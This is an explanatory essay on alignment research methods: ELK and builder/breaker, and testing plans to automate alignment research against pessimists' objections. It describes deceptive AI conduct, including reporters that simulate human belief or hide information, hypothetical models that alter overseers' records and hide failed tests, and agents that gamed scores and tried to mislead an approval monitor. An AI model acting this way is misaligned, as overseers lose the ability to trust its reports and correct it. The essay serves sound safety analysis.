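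The builder then gives people AI assistants that help them learn whatever the predictor has learned. Christiano and colleagues grant that the assistants are honest, but the repair still assumes that people can acquire the knowledge at a reasonable cost. Training may find patterns far more cheaply than people can. For example, a future system that explains why a protein folds as it does might cost much more to train than one that only predicts the shape. The breaker describes a reporter whose answers match what the best-informed people would believe, given all the assistance the developers can afford. Those answers will be wrong whenever the predictor has learned more than those people could. This break works only because Christiano and colleagues require a solution to be affordable, since they expect someone to build the cheaper, unsafe system otherwise.

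In the last of these repairs, people search directly for the picture of the world that best predicts the videos, and adopt it as their own. This assumes that they can still find the diamond in it. The best picture might describe only atoms, or something stranger, and have nothing that corresponds to "diamond" or "robber". People could then predict every video perfectly and still not know how to label the scenes. The builder would still face the original problem of translating between the AI's concepts and human ones.

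### Five penalties

The builder can also keep the same training data and penalise a feature expected in a human simulator but not in a direct translator. Christiano and colleagues tried several of these penalties.

| What the training penalises | Why this should favour honesty | How the breaker replies |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | A human simulator has to contain a whole model of human thinking, while a translator needs only to link some concepts. | If the predictor is large enough, translating it is more complicated than modelling a person. |
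| Computing time | A translator can look up what the predictor has already worked out. | The human reasoning needed in training may be fairly easy, while translation takes longer as the predictor grows. |
| Waiting for the predictor's final results | The predictor works out that a theft has happened before it works out the final video. | A thief may rig the camera before deciding whether to steal. What people will believe is then settled before the truth is. |
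| Working with many different predictors | A human simulator needs only the video, so it would work with almost any predictor. | A dishonest reporter can check for the predictor it expects and talk nonsense if it finds another. |
| Inconsistent answers | A human simulator reports tampering when people could see it, but not in a nearly identical scene where they couldn't. | A dishonest reporter can learn to look consistent on any check that people are able to apply. |

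Some of the breaker's replies are weaker than others. The paper could not rule out a set of training scenes that would make honesty much quicker than simulation, and it calls its argument against the consistency penalty "very far from watertight". None of the penalties is enough in the worst case, though some might still help in practice.

The breaker also assumed that both the predictor and the human reason with a Bayes net, a diagram whose arrows show which facts depend on which others. This assumption is unrealistically tidy, but the authors replied that an AI could reason this way about some things and that an honest reporter should be able to handle it. They did not consider success in this simple case a solution to the whole problem.

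Christiano gave perhaps a 50 per cent chance that a worst-case solution to the diamond problem exists and a 25 per cent chance of major progress within a year.

At the start of 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) invited outsiders to play builder and received 197 proposals. According to its *ELK prize results*, ARC awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, a total of $274,000. To win a prize, a proposal had to survive all the breaks ARC had already listed. ARC then described new breaks for the main families of proposals, which covered about 90 per cent of the entries.

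One prize-winning proposal was to penalise a reporter whose answers change suddenly when the world barely changes. Its example was a thief who puts a screen showing a picture of the diamond in front of the camera. He takes a second to raise it on his first attempt, then halves the time on each later attempt. By the tenth, the screen goes up in about two thousandths of a second, between two frames of the video. Almost nothing has changed since the ninth attempt, so an honest reporter would give nearly the same answers, but a human simulator would switch from "the diamond is gone" to "the diamond is safe". The proposal assumed that small changes in the world correspond to small changes inside the predictor. But if the predictor stores its knowledge as sentences, adding the word "not" is a small change that reverses the meaning, and even an honest reporter's answers would jump.

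Another popular idea was to reward the reporter when a second AI could use its answers, since a human simulator's answers contain little information about what really happened. A dishonest reporter could cheat by hiding information in its choice of words. The builder can prevent that by allowing only short answers and checking that they are consistent. The reporter might then hide the information in its answers to questions the video can't settle, such as what is happening on the far side of the Moon. Judges can exclude such irrelevant questions, but the video also can't settle some relevant ones, such as whether someone has tampered with the camera. The Alignment Research Center thought this second break needed a substantial extra assumption, so it gave prizes to proposals that only the second break could defeat. Proposals that could be defeated by the simple word-choice trick received at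 most an honourable mention.

The contest produced some tricks and breaks that were new to ARC, but most entries explored approaches it had already considered. This may be because there are few natural repairs, or because everyone had read the same report and started from its examples. ARC wrote the breaks and judged the entries, so the results are little evidence of whether other critics would have found the same faults.

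### Weighing breaks by their probability

Abram Demski adapted the method in *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*. He sees it as a cooperative game in which both players want a plan that works. The builder is mainly responsible for finding good plans and the breaker for rejecting bad ones.

In Demski's version, the builder can argue that a plan will probably work, and the weight of the breaker's story depends on how likely it is. Suppose a plan works if at least one of several coins lands heads. The breaker says they might all land tails. With ten coins, the chance of that is 1 in 1,024, which may be too high if failure would kill everyone. With a billion coins, the chance is so small that the builder can ignore it.

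One improbable story can also be a sign of many more like it, which together may be too likely to ignore. So before dismissing a story as unlikely, the builder should ask how many others resemble it.

Demski thinks people often mistake a breaker's stories for predictions. Someone who reads about AI systems that seize control of their own reward, as AIXI would, may conclude that researchers are confident this will happen. The breaker claims only that rewards can't rule it out, because an AI that cares about the reward itself scores just as well in training as one that cares about the task. The breaker would also attack a plan that depended on the AI seizing its reward, since that plan would be about as bad as one that depended on the AI not doing so.

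Demski also suggests measuring a plan's safety margin by counting how many of its assumptions can be false before no argument for its safety holds. Suppose three arguments each rely on a different pair of three assumptions. If any one assumption is false, one argument still holds, so the margin is one. He warns that a writer can inflate this number by accepting weak arguments, and adds that researchers in the field would be glad to have even one argument good enough to give a margin of zero.

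In the comments, Alex Turner, an alignment researcher who posts as TurnTrout, objected that the method encourages people to assume one speculative danger after another until they are exploring "a tiny and contorted part of solution-space". He gave the hope for worst-case robustness as an example. He also described an AI that has learned from human data and then receives a reward whenever it approaches a diamond, which might lead it to value either diamonds or the reward. Turner thought the outcome would depend on details of the training that researchers could study. But he often saw people conclude from the breaker's story that ordinary reinforcement learning won't work, instead of asking which settings would make the story true.

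Suppose, using invented numbers, that a simple method works unless a certain danger is real, and that there is a 20 per cent chance the danger is real. A complicated method would work either way, but there is only a 10 per cent chance that anyone can get it to work. A researcher who assumes the danger is real will spend her time on the complicated method, although the simple one is eight times as likely to succeed. An experiment that could show whether the danger is real might be more useful than work on either method.

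Demski replied that the builder can answer the breaker's story with the kind of argument Turner had made, or run the experiment. He added that researchers who get stuck should return to ideas they had set aside. If they treat every story as a decisive refutation, he suggested, they may be misusing the method. Turner partly agreed, saying he had been criticising the practice as he remembered it, not the ideal version.

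Demski and Turner still disagreed about how much experiments can show. Demski admitted to a bias against experiments, because he doubted that observations of today's systems would hold for much more capable ones. He suspected that a large enough network contains, by chance, some part that models the training process, and that training has to actively select against that part. Turner thought this argument could be made against any way of scoring an AI, even a perfect one. Demski expected that developers would need to score what happens inside the network as well as its outputs.

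Turner's objection is harder to answer for Christiano's version than for Demski's. Under worst-case rules, the builder has to show that the breaker's story is impossible, or add an explicit assumption that excludes it. Showing that the story is unlikely isn't enough. Christiano reduced the problem by recommending that theory and experiments go on in parallel. He thought there was perhaps a 50 per cent chance that no big theoretical insight was coming and that only experiments would matter.

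### An exercise for newcomers

In most sciences, beginners develop judgement by running experiments that go wrong. Newcomers to AI safety cannot do this with a technology that does not exist yet, so an exercise posted on the EA Forum in 2023 has them play both builder and breaker.

In the builder phase, the participant writes down how people might avoid extinction or disempowerment by advanced AI. A paragraph is enough, and the plan can rely on politics as well as technology. She should think it has a decent chance of working, though a pessimist may settle for 5 or 10 per cent. She should ignore what experts think, because the aim is to form her own view.

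In the breaker phase, the researcher picks the part of the plan that seems weakest and makes it as detailed as she can. She should look for one or two flaws that break the plan and leave out far-fetched ones. Christiano would keep a far-fetched flaw as long as it was possible, but a beginner who collects weak objections may never believe any of them and so learn nothing. The phase ends when she has become much more pessimistic about the plan as written. She then repairs it and starts again, or drops it if it needs too many repairs. She also shows it to other people, because they will see flaws that she can't.

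The worked example is an AI that only answers questions and takes no actions, often called an oracle. The builder argues that it would be useful and would have no reason to act against anyone. The breaker asks what happens if, six months later, a rival company builds an AI that does act. The safe oracle would do nothing to prevent a disaster caused by that AI. So the builder proposes asking the oracle which research projects are dangerous and how to persuade the people running them to stop. The example ends there, but the next flaw seems fairly easy to find. An AI that chooses words for their effect on people is no longer just answering questions, so the original reason for thinking it safe is weaker.

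The exercise's author had run an earlier version as a workshop and was confident that the idea is useful, but based this confidence on personal experience.

### Christiano and ARC in 2026

Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in 2026, after leading technical work on AI safety for the US government. In *Returning to ARC*, he estimates a 20 to 30 per cent chance that existing methods of alignment and control will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. By "break down" he means that developers could no longer get competitive work out of an AI without it taking over. He sees ARC's research as a backup in case this happens. He does not expect the failures to show researchers what to do, because an AI that breaks into a company's systems to earn reward could start trying to seize power just by getting smarter.

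ARC now hopes to find mechanistic explanations of neural networks, which account for a network's behaviour by what its internal calculations do. Researchers could use such an explanation to predict how an AI will act in situations it has not met, then train it to act better in them. The plan assumes that every pattern in a computation has a good explanation, and that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the behaviour was. Christiano considers the first assumption very likely but gives the second less than even odds. ARC cannot yet fully explain even the simplest networks it studies.

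He gives ARC about a 10 per cent chance of reaching its most ambitious goals in time. He estimates that its work over the next few years will reduce the risk of an AI takeover by about a fiftieth, for example from 20 per cent to 19.6 per cent. If the plan is going to fail, he thinks there is a good chance ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months.

The new plan has a problem similar to the human simulator. Christiano told a commenter that ARC's method would never report that an AI is trying to take over. Developers would instead ask the AI how likely they would be to find something horribly wrong if they investigated, and the figure should jump when a takeover attempt began. He then broke this proposal himself by describing a takeover that no investigation would reveal. The figure would stay low, because the question is about what people would find, not what happened. To repair the proposal,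 he suggested asking what people would find if they shut down every AI and investigated at the most damning moment. He thought this would achieve most of what he wants but was "still far from bulletproof".

Another commenter doubted that any explanation of a network could be enough. Whether an AI has served a person's intentions depends on what the person meant, what they were mistaken about and who else was affected, and the network's calculations do not contain all of that. Christiano and colleagues had tried to avoid this difficulty in 2021 by asking only about plain facts, such as where the diamond is.

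Christiano has also moved somewhat closer to Turner's view of experiments. He says he underrated scientific understanding in 2016 and now thinks it should make up the large majority of alignment work, with a smaller effort to find fundamentally new methods.

In September 2026 Christiano joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit parent and its Safety and Security Committee. The OpenAI Foundation said that in his government role he would stay out of all matters concerning OpenAI and all model evaluations. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that there was now a meaningful risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term. He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level. He wanted the rest of the world to judge AI developers by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify.

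## How do you put a real proposal through the pessimist's objections?

AI developers want AI systems to do much of the research on aligning their successors. Leike's plan from January 2026 is one version, and companies are already handing over a good deal of their work. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) collects what the companies have disclosed. Anthropic estimated that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of AI effort for every workday of human labour. These figures cover all AI research, not only alignment, but they make the proposal worth testing now.

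A builder and a breaker could test a real proposal, but the breaker would have to invent the objections. The procedure below instead starts from objections that well-known critics already hold.

1. Write the proposal as claims, with the assumptions behind each.
2. State the pessimist's view so well that he would accept it as his own.
3. Put his standing objections to the proposal.
4. For each objection, write a concrete story in which the proposal fails.
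5. Answer the story, change the proposal, or record the objection as open.
6. Name the crux, the claim on which the disagreement turns, and say what observation would settle it.
7. Have a real pessimist judge the result.

### The proposal as claims

Carlsmith set out one of the most careful versions of the proposal in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025). Like Leike, he wants developers to aim first for an AI that can safely do alignment research as well as the best human experts. His main reason is that safety research will fall behind if AI speeds up the research that makes AI more capable while safety research still depends on a small number of people.

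He also argues that building such a researcher cannot be harder than building an aligned superintelligence, because an aligned superintelligence would be one. So anyone who thinks people could align a superintelligence unaided should also think people could build such a researcher.

| Claim | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| AI systems can do alignment research as well as the best people. | They have good judgement about research as well as engineering skill. |
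| Developers can get them to do it. | The systems do not sabotage the work or hold back, and training rewards good research, not research that looks good. |
| Somebody can tell good results from bad ones. | The errors are of a kind that the checkers notice. |
| Methods that work on the models tested will work on the next model. | The next model does not differ in a way that matters. |
| The work is finished in time. | Companies give it enough staff, computing power and time. |

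The plausibility of the third claim depends on the kind of research. Some research only has to change a number, such as how often a model flatters its users, and anyone can check whether the number changed. Empirical research also needs interpretation, but Carlsmith thinks scientists have a good record of judging it because they can test its predictions. People often have to rely on conceptual research, such as overall strategies, accounts of new dangers and safety cases, before they can test it. In those cases they can only think and argue about it, and Carlsmith considers their record in such fields weak.

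He would therefore automate the empirical research first and use it to find better ways of checking the rest. He is cautiously optimistic that people can build the AI researcher without relying on major conceptual advances that nobody can test. But he admits that the safety case for it would be partly conceptual, because somebody has to combine many kinds of evidence into one judgement of the risk.

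### Research with a score and without one

The most direct evidence for the proposal is an experiment that Anthropic published in August 2026. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had copies of Claude Opus 4.8 look for training methods that would reduce ten faults in small, openly available models. The faults were:

- sycophancy (giving way to a user's mistaken belief)
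- jailbreaks (obeying a harmful request in disguise)
- prompt injection (following instructions hidden in data)
- power seeking
- deception
- hallucination
- social bias
- privacy violations
- reward hacking
- concealing uncertainty

Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results. Once an AI monitor had approved the code, the agent trained the model for about half an hour on one chip, and a separate program scored it. The agents could read one another's results and build on them.

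The score for each test was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

A model that rose from 0.4 to 0.7 would have closed half the gap to 1. Chen and colleagues combined three to five such tests using a geometric mean, which penalises uneven progress. Results of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.075 have an ordinary average of 0.425 but a geometric mean of 0.3, and a single zero makes the score zero.

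The agents raised the score for all ten faults. For every fault, their leading method also beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen. The gains held on models between 1.8 and 4.7 times as large. Tests with Petri, a tool for the kind of audit Leike described, in which one AI system provokes another, also showed gains for almost every fault.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety contributed 30 ideas covering seven of the faults, with up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults, and took 6.4 hours on average to do so. Starting the agents from a human idea did not improve their results.

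The comparison was unequal, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The researchers submitted their ideas without seeing the scores, while the agents could learn from each attempt. The agents' result was also the best of about 150, which favours lucky scores. If all 150 methods were equally good and their scores differed only by random noise, the top score would on average be about 2.6 standard deviations too high. The experiment shows that agents can produce many useful methods cheaply, at about $4 an hour compared with $150 for a researcher, but not that they have better ideas than people.

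In a final experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on aligning an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8 that had received only part of its alignment training. After about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 had raised the model's Petri score to 65 per cent, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released. This is the closest anyone has come to testing the proposal itself, in which a weaker system aligns a stronger one.

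Chen and colleagues limit their conclusion to faults that public tests or automated audits can measure. The version on Anthropic's blog has a bolder title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, but it states the same limit.

The same model did much worse on research that had no score to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave two agents running Opus 4.8 the central question of one unpublished conference paper each. One question was about controlling the personas that language models adopt, and the other about detecting when a model's data has changed. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for its running costs and a further budget for experiments. Researchers who had written the original papers reviewed the results and rejected both, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1.

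The agents did all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, and their first hypotheses resembled the original researchers' own. But they tested those hypotheses on small or artificial datasets and gave them up too soon. One agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried a few unsuccessful ways of detecting changed data and concluded that no such method could work, which the reviewer called "a huge leap".

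The agents also had AI reviewers, which found many of the same faults as the human reviewers. In about fifteen rounds, an agent's own reviewer never recommended acceptance, but the agents added caveats instead of starting again. Both finished with more than half of their running budget unused.

Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew an AI had written them. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly. A second run of one question, with a different model and software, produced similar failures.

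Together, the two studies support the first claim in the table for research with a score and count against it for research without one. The score may not fully explain the difference, because the tasks also differed in length and in the standard the work had to meet.

### Stating the pessimist's view

The economist Bryan Caplan proposed the ideological Turing test in 2011, after Paul Krugman claimed that liberals could describe conservative views accurately but conservatives couldn't describe liberal ones accurately. The test adapts Alan Turing's suggestion to judge a machine by whether people could tell its typed answers from a person's. Caplan's version puts one impostor in a chat room with five people who hold a view. Others who hold it question all six, then vote on who is pretending. If they can only guess, they will pick the impostor about one time in six.

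Someone testing a proposal can do this with less effort. She writes a page explaining why the pessimist expects the proposal to fail, mixes it with pages by real pessimists, and asks other pessimists to find hers. If they can't, she may still have learned only the view's vocabulary and not the reasons for it, but if they can, that is good evidence that she is about to answer an argument pessimists don't make.

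Pessimists don't demand proof or certainty. Yudkowsky makes this clear in *AGI Ruin*, his 2022 list of reasons to expect disaster, hosted by MIRI. He would accept an AI that could carry out a decisive task with less than a 50 per cent chance of killing more than a billion people. He also thinks alignment is possible. If a textbook arrived from a hundred years in the future with the simple methods that work, he thinks people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months.

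The pessimist might accept this summary of his view. An AI much smarter than people will not be friendly by default, and nobody knows how to give it a chosen goal. Developers can test their methods only on systems too weak to kill everyone, but the first system strong enough to do so will have options the earlier ones lacked. If it is misaligned, nobody will survive to correct the mistake. People could probably solve the problem with a century and unlimited attempts, but they are not on course to solve it in the time they have. Handing the work to AI doesn't avoid the problem, because an AI capable of doing it would be one that people don't yet know how to align.

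### Evidence from weaker systems

*AGI Ruin* argues that developers cannot train a dangerous AI by letting it do lethal things and correcting it afterwards, so they have to train it in safe conditions and rely on the results carrying over to dangerous ones. Yudkowsky expects some problems to appear only in very capable systems, and others to return after a fix that worked on weaker ones. Soares made a similar objection in 2022, when he reviewed several research plans and argued that most missed the hard part. He expects a "sharp left turn", when an AI's abilities begin to apply much more widely but its alignment fails to keep up.

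Suppose an AI company finds a training method that makes models more honest, and it works on eight models in a row. These models have actually learned to say whatever their overseers would approve of after checking. That has always meant telling the truth, because the overseers could check nearly everything. The ninth model has the same goal, but it is skilled enough to alter the records the overseers check. It hides its failed safety tests because failed tests lose approval. The company sees a perfect record and puts the model in charge of training the tenth.

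Chen and colleagues' methods also worked on larger models, which is some evidence that they carry over to more capable ones. But all of these models were small, and none could have altered its overseers' records, so the result doesn't address the pessimist's scenario. The experiment with Sonnet 5 is more relevant, although the two models in it were close in ability. Chen and colleagues also did not test whether the improvements last through extensive further reinforcement learning.

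The proposal would be better if researchers produced the later problem early, by giving weaker models a record system that is easy to alter and seeing whether they stay honest. Yudkowsky agrees that this helps if people foresee the dangerous problems, manage to produce them in the laboratory and find solutions that still work on the real thing. He adds that it "sounds possibly kinda hard". Chen and colleagues suggest training a model on the faults of past generations to predict those of the next, which might help people foresee the problems.

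The tests themselves also need to be checked. Pistillo and colleagues report that standard alignment tests recently failed to distinguish normal models from ones that researchers had deliberately trained to be misaligned. The revised proposal should therefore count a good result only if it comes from a test that has already picked out such models. This still doesn't answer the objection for problems that nobody foresees.

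### No second try

Yudkowsky thinks most of the danger comes from having to succeed on the first attempt that matters. Christiano replied to Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* with *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He agreed that people have to get alignment right on the first critical try, but he thought they could learn a great deal from experiments and failures before then. Yudkowsky also says in *AGI Ruin* that people can gather all sorts of information from weaker systems, so the two disagree about how much that information is worth.

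Automated research involves a series of tries. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple model from the UK's AI Security Institute in which people and one generation of agents estimate the probability that the next generation is not scheming. If the estimate is good enough, the new agents join the team that assesses their own successors. If each assessment has a 95 per cent chance of being right, given that the earlier ones were, the chance that ten in a row are right is about 60 per cent. A wrong assessment can also make later ones worse by adding a misaligned agent to the team.

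Pistillo and colleagues call this a "misalignment cycle". It could start with an agent that selects training data for its successor. The agent scored lower in its own training whenever it reported a mistake, so it learned to treat such reports as bad examples and removes them. The successor reports fewer of its mistakes and looks safer. People approve it, and it helps write the tests for the next model. After four generations, the tests no longer contain anything that would reveal the problem, although no agent planned to hide it.

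The company could break this cycle by keeping some tests that people or much older models wrote, and by barring any agent from both training and assessing its successor. People could also keep control of irreversible decisions. Carlsmith distinguishes automated research from "hand-off", the stage at which people no longer do anything meaningful to ensure that the research is safe or good. The proposal can automate research without reaching that stage.

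Companies will be under pressure not to stop. According to Pistillo and colleagues, people still decide whether to release a model or start a costly training run, but companies may soon delegate these decisions to AI. Anthropic has reported that Claude spends about 80 per cent of its working sessions waiting for human input. Without that wait, a typical session would finish five times as fast, so a company that keeps people involved gives up a lot of speed.

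These changes weaken the objection by making a mistake less likely to spread, but they do not resolve it. Somebody will still have to deploy the first system that could take over, and the changes do not provide a second attempt if that deployment fails.

### Optimising the measure

A measure tends to become less reliable when people optimise for it, a problem known as Goodhart's law. Yudkowsky applies the idea to training an AI against a detector of bad thoughts. The training will produce some better thoughts and some bad thoughts that the detector misses.

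Chen and colleagues' agents are a good test of this worry because they only optimised measures. The researchers found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26, an agent resubmitted the same method in the hope of a luckier score. Ten involved training data that copied the format of a test, and in eight an agent tried to mislead the monitor that approved its plans. Some attempts did more than one of these. Only one of the 39 reached the top three for its fault, and it was a lucky repeat of a method that already worked. The monitoring seems to have been adequate for these agents, but Chen and colleagues note that the agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

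Optimisation may also have reduced abilities that the safety scores did not measure. Each method had to pass a check that the model had kept its general abilities. According to the appendix to the blog version, the models' ability to follow detailed instructions nevertheless fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. All ten passed the check because each drop was within the margin of error. Chen and colleagues explain that the check could reliably detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. If the changes were independent and due only to chance, all ten would be drops about once in 1,000 times. The cases were not fully independent, but a real decline seems likely.

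A more serious failure could happen if a company let its agents spend months improving a model's audit score. The scenarios an AI auditor invents tend to share some feature, such as unusually tidy files. The agents try hundreds of sets of training data, and the highest-scoring set happens to teach the model to be careful whenever the files are tidy. The score rises from 65 to 95 per cent, but the model behaves as it did before with real customers, whose files are untidy.

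Chen and colleagues took several precautions against this. They optimised several tests at once, after finding that training on one test alone did not generalise. In their main experiments, they kept one test hidden and used Petri only at the end. For larger models, they rejected any method that made the model more aware of being tested. These precautions answer the pessimist's objection well. In the experiment with Sonnet 5, however, the agent optimised for Petri, and the published comparison with the released model also uses Petri, so that comparison lacks the safeguard that made the main results convincing.

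The proposal should require a new audit for each model, written by people who have no part in the training. The company should run the audit once, before release, and then retire it. If the company used it to choose among 50 candidates, passing the audit would become another thing the models were optimized for.

That change mostly answers the objection for faults that somebody knows how to measure, but leaves it open for the rest. Chen and colleagues point out that some faults are too new or too rare for anyone to have written a test, so the agents would have nothing to improve.

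### Fooling the checker

The proposal is weakest where people have to judge the research themselves. Bowkis and colleagues argue that it could fail there even if no AI is scheming. They focus on "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which have no clear standard of success and which people systematically misjudge. An example is deciding how far the results of an experiment on a small model apply to a large one.

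Scientists have misjudged such questions before. In the nineteenth century, most physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether. Experiments eventually corrected them, but alignment researchers may not have time to correct a mistake that leads to the release of a misaligned system.

People make these errors too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect AI's errors to be harder to find. Training on human approval removes only the mistakes that reviewers notice. An AI's mistakes may also look unlike human ones, and its arguments may eventually be too difficult for people to follow. An AI can also produce far more papers than people have time to read, and copies of one model tend to share the same blind spots.

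Shared blind spots matter even when each paper is individually sound. Suppose a company starts with even odds that its new model is scheming. Its agents write ten papers, each reporting a result that is twice as likely if the model is not scheming as if it is. If the papers are independent, the odds against scheming become 2¹⁰ to 1, and the probability of scheming falls to about 0.1 per cent.

Now suppose that all ten papers assume that a model's written reasoning shows what it is really doing. There is a 10 per cent chance that this assumption is false, in which case a scheming model would produce the same good results. The chance of seeing those results from a schemer is then

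0.9 × (1/2)¹⁰ + 0.1 ≈ 0.101,

and the probability that the model is scheming is 0.101 / (1 + 0.101), or about 9 per cent. That is more than 90 times the first answer.

In the failure story, the agents write 400 such papers and a summary that puts the risk at 0.1 per cent. The company's reviewers read the summary and 20 of the papers, and find nothing wrong. Many of the papers cite one another, which makes the evidence look broader than it is. The company releases the model because everybody involved, including the agents, has honestly made the same mistake.

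Christiano's reply to Yudkowsky gives the best general answer, which is that checking research is much easier than producing it in almost every field. Carlsmith adds that people at this stage only have to check work at the level of a top human expert, not a superintelligence. To make checking easier, they can divide a large question into smaller ones or have AI systems debate it. They can also study how the AI was trained and how it behaves on questions whose answers they know, to judge how far to trust it on the rest.

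Bowkis and colleagues doubt that existing methods of this kind are enough. Some of the smaller questions will still need difficult judgements. Most of the methods also assume that the answers are simple to combine, and the example of the ten papers shows that they aren't.

Kirgis and colleagues' results are mixed on this point. The AI reviewers found the most damaging faults but listed them among many minor ones, and the agents treated every fault as equally important. Since both papers were bad, the experiment couldn't show whether the reviewers would recognise a good one. Encouragingly, the agents did not hide their failures. They gave up attractive claims when the evidence went against them, and the lead agent caught five cases in which its assistants had invented or misreported results.

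How much people check also matters. Pistillo and colleagues report that Anthropic's AI monitors flag about 100,000 records of agents' work a week, and people read about 50 of them. The monitors flag only one or two records in every thousand, so people read at most about one in a million of all records. These monitors look for harmful behaviour, not scientific mistakes, but it is hard to see how people could read a much larger share of the research.

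The proposal could be narrowed so that, for now, AI does only research whose results an experiment can test, while people write the overall safety assessment. They should list the assumptions that several papers share and work out how the estimate changes if each one is false. This would have exposed the mistake in the story if somebody had noticed the assumption. The objection remains open because there is no good way yet to handle assumptions that nobody notices.

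### Finding the crux

Listing agreements first, as Christiano does, removes points that only look like disagreements. Carlsmith and the pessimists agree that an AI can score well without being aligned, that a scheming AI could sabotage the research, and that a mistake with a powerful enough system could be irreversible. Carlsmith calls failure "worryingly plausible". He and Yudkowsky differ mostly about whether people can check the research and whether what works on safe systems will work on dangerous ones.

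To find out whether a claim is a crux, each side can imagine learning the answer. If people couldn't catch serious errors in AI research, Carlsmith's plan would lose its first stage, and an optimist should abandon it or change it a great deal. If they could, a pessimist would lose one objection but could still say that the results won't carry over. So whether people can catch these errors is a crux for the optimist but only part of one for the pessimist.

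An experiment could largely settle it. Bowkis and colleagues suggest that one team use an AI to hide errors in a collection of research papers while another team, with AI help, tries to find them. Suppose there are 200 papers and 40 contain an error that reverses the conclusion. If the reviewers catch 90 per cent of these and reject no sound papers, 4 of the remaining 164 papers will be wrong, or about 2.4 per cent. If they catch half, 20 of the remaining 180 will be wrong, or about 11 per cent.

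The teams could repeat the experiment with stronger AI authors and reviewers of the same skill as before, because the trend would be more informative than any one result. A pessimist should become more hopeful about checking if the reviewers caught 90, 88 and 91 per cent of the errors over three generations of AI authors, while an optimist should stop relying on it if they caught 90, 70 and 45 per cent. Each side should write down beforehand which results would change its mind.

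Errors that an AI inserts on request may be easier to find than those it makes after years of training to please reviewers. The experiment should therefore also include errors that agents make on their own, in projects whose answers researchers already know but have not published. Kirgis and colleagues' method would work for this.

It is harder to think of an observation that would settle whether results carry over to dangerous systems. But before each new model, researchers could record which faults they expect and which fixes they expect to last. If these predictions were right several times in a row, including after a large jump in ability, Soares's sharp left turn would look less likely. A pessimist could still reasonably object that none of those models had been able to take over.

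### A real pessimist as judge

The judge should be someone who expects the proposal to fail, because people who only play the critic tend to criticise less effectively than people who actually disagree. She should write down her own objections before she reads the replies. Otherwise she may overlook whatever the list leaves out, as people did with the shortened fault trees. She then says whether the statement of her view is fair, which reply is weakest and what would have to change for her to mark an open objection as answered. The proposal's supporters can dispute her reasons but should not change her verdict.

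A judge who knew *AGI Ruin* well would probably notice that one of its objections is missing. Yudkowsky argues that no AI is both weak enough to be safe and strong enough to stop others from building a dangerous one. By the same reasoning, an AI that can solve alignment may already be able to deceive the people it works for. Some pessimists go further and expect any AI that can do serious science to scheme by default.

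Carlsmith replies that the AI needs only the ability of a top human expert, with its advantage coming from speed and numbers. He thinks systems could reach that level before they can escape human control, and that they might not scheme, particularly if they resemble current models. If they do scheme, he would consider using them for a while on research that people can check very thoroughly, though he calls this very dangerous and would look for another plan first. Chen and colleagues' agents were useful without being able to take over, but they worked on known faults in small models. Nobody has shown that an equally safe system could do the harder research, so this objection also remains open.

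| Objection | Best reply | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence from weak systems may not carry over to strong ones. | Produce later problems early, and trust only tests that can pick out deliberately misaligned models. | Proposal changed; open for problems nobody foresees |
| Some failures allow no second try. | Keep people in charge of irreversible decisions, and don't let an agent both train and assess its successor. | Weaker, but open |
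| Optimising a measure breaks it. | Use several measures and a fresh audit that the company runs once. | Mostly answered for faults that people can measure; open for the rest |
| The checker may be fooled. | Start with research that experiments can test, list shared assumptions, and measure how many hidden errors reviewers catch. | Open; the experiment with hidden errors could settle much of it |
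| An AI weak enough to be safe is too weak to help. | Many fast researchers of human ability may be enough. | Open |

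## Does arguing the other side improve people's judgement?

People can describe in detail how their plans might fail and remain just as confident in them. Psychologists have studied this mostly with everyday tasks such as essays and tax returns, because they can check people's forecasts a few weeks later.

### The planning fallacy

The planning fallacy is people's tendency to underestimate how long their own tasks will take. *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (Buehler, Griffin and Ross, 1994) found it in both academic and everyday tasks. Participants based their predictions on their plans rather than on how long similar tasks had taken them, and they explained past delays in ways that made the delays seem irrelevant. They did not underestimate how long other people would take.

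The obvious remedy is to have people imagine things going badly. Newby-Clark, Ross and colleagues (2000) tested this in five experiments in *People Focus on Optimistic Scenarios and Disregard Pessimistic Scenarios*. In the first, 81 students each chose an assignment due within three weeks and described how they would complete it in one of three scenarios: the best case, the worst case or a realistic one. All the students then said when they would finish if their story came true, and when they really expected to finish.

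| Story | Average finish if the story came true | Average finish they really expected |
|---|---|---|
| Best case | 2.4 days before the deadline | 1.5 days before |
| Realistic | 1.4 days before | 1.1 days before |
| Worst case | 0.7 days after | 1.4 days before |

The students who had just imagined everything going wrong made about the same real prediction as the others. Across all three groups, students expected to finish 1.35 days early on average and finished almost exactly on the deadline. One in five missed it, though none had expected to.

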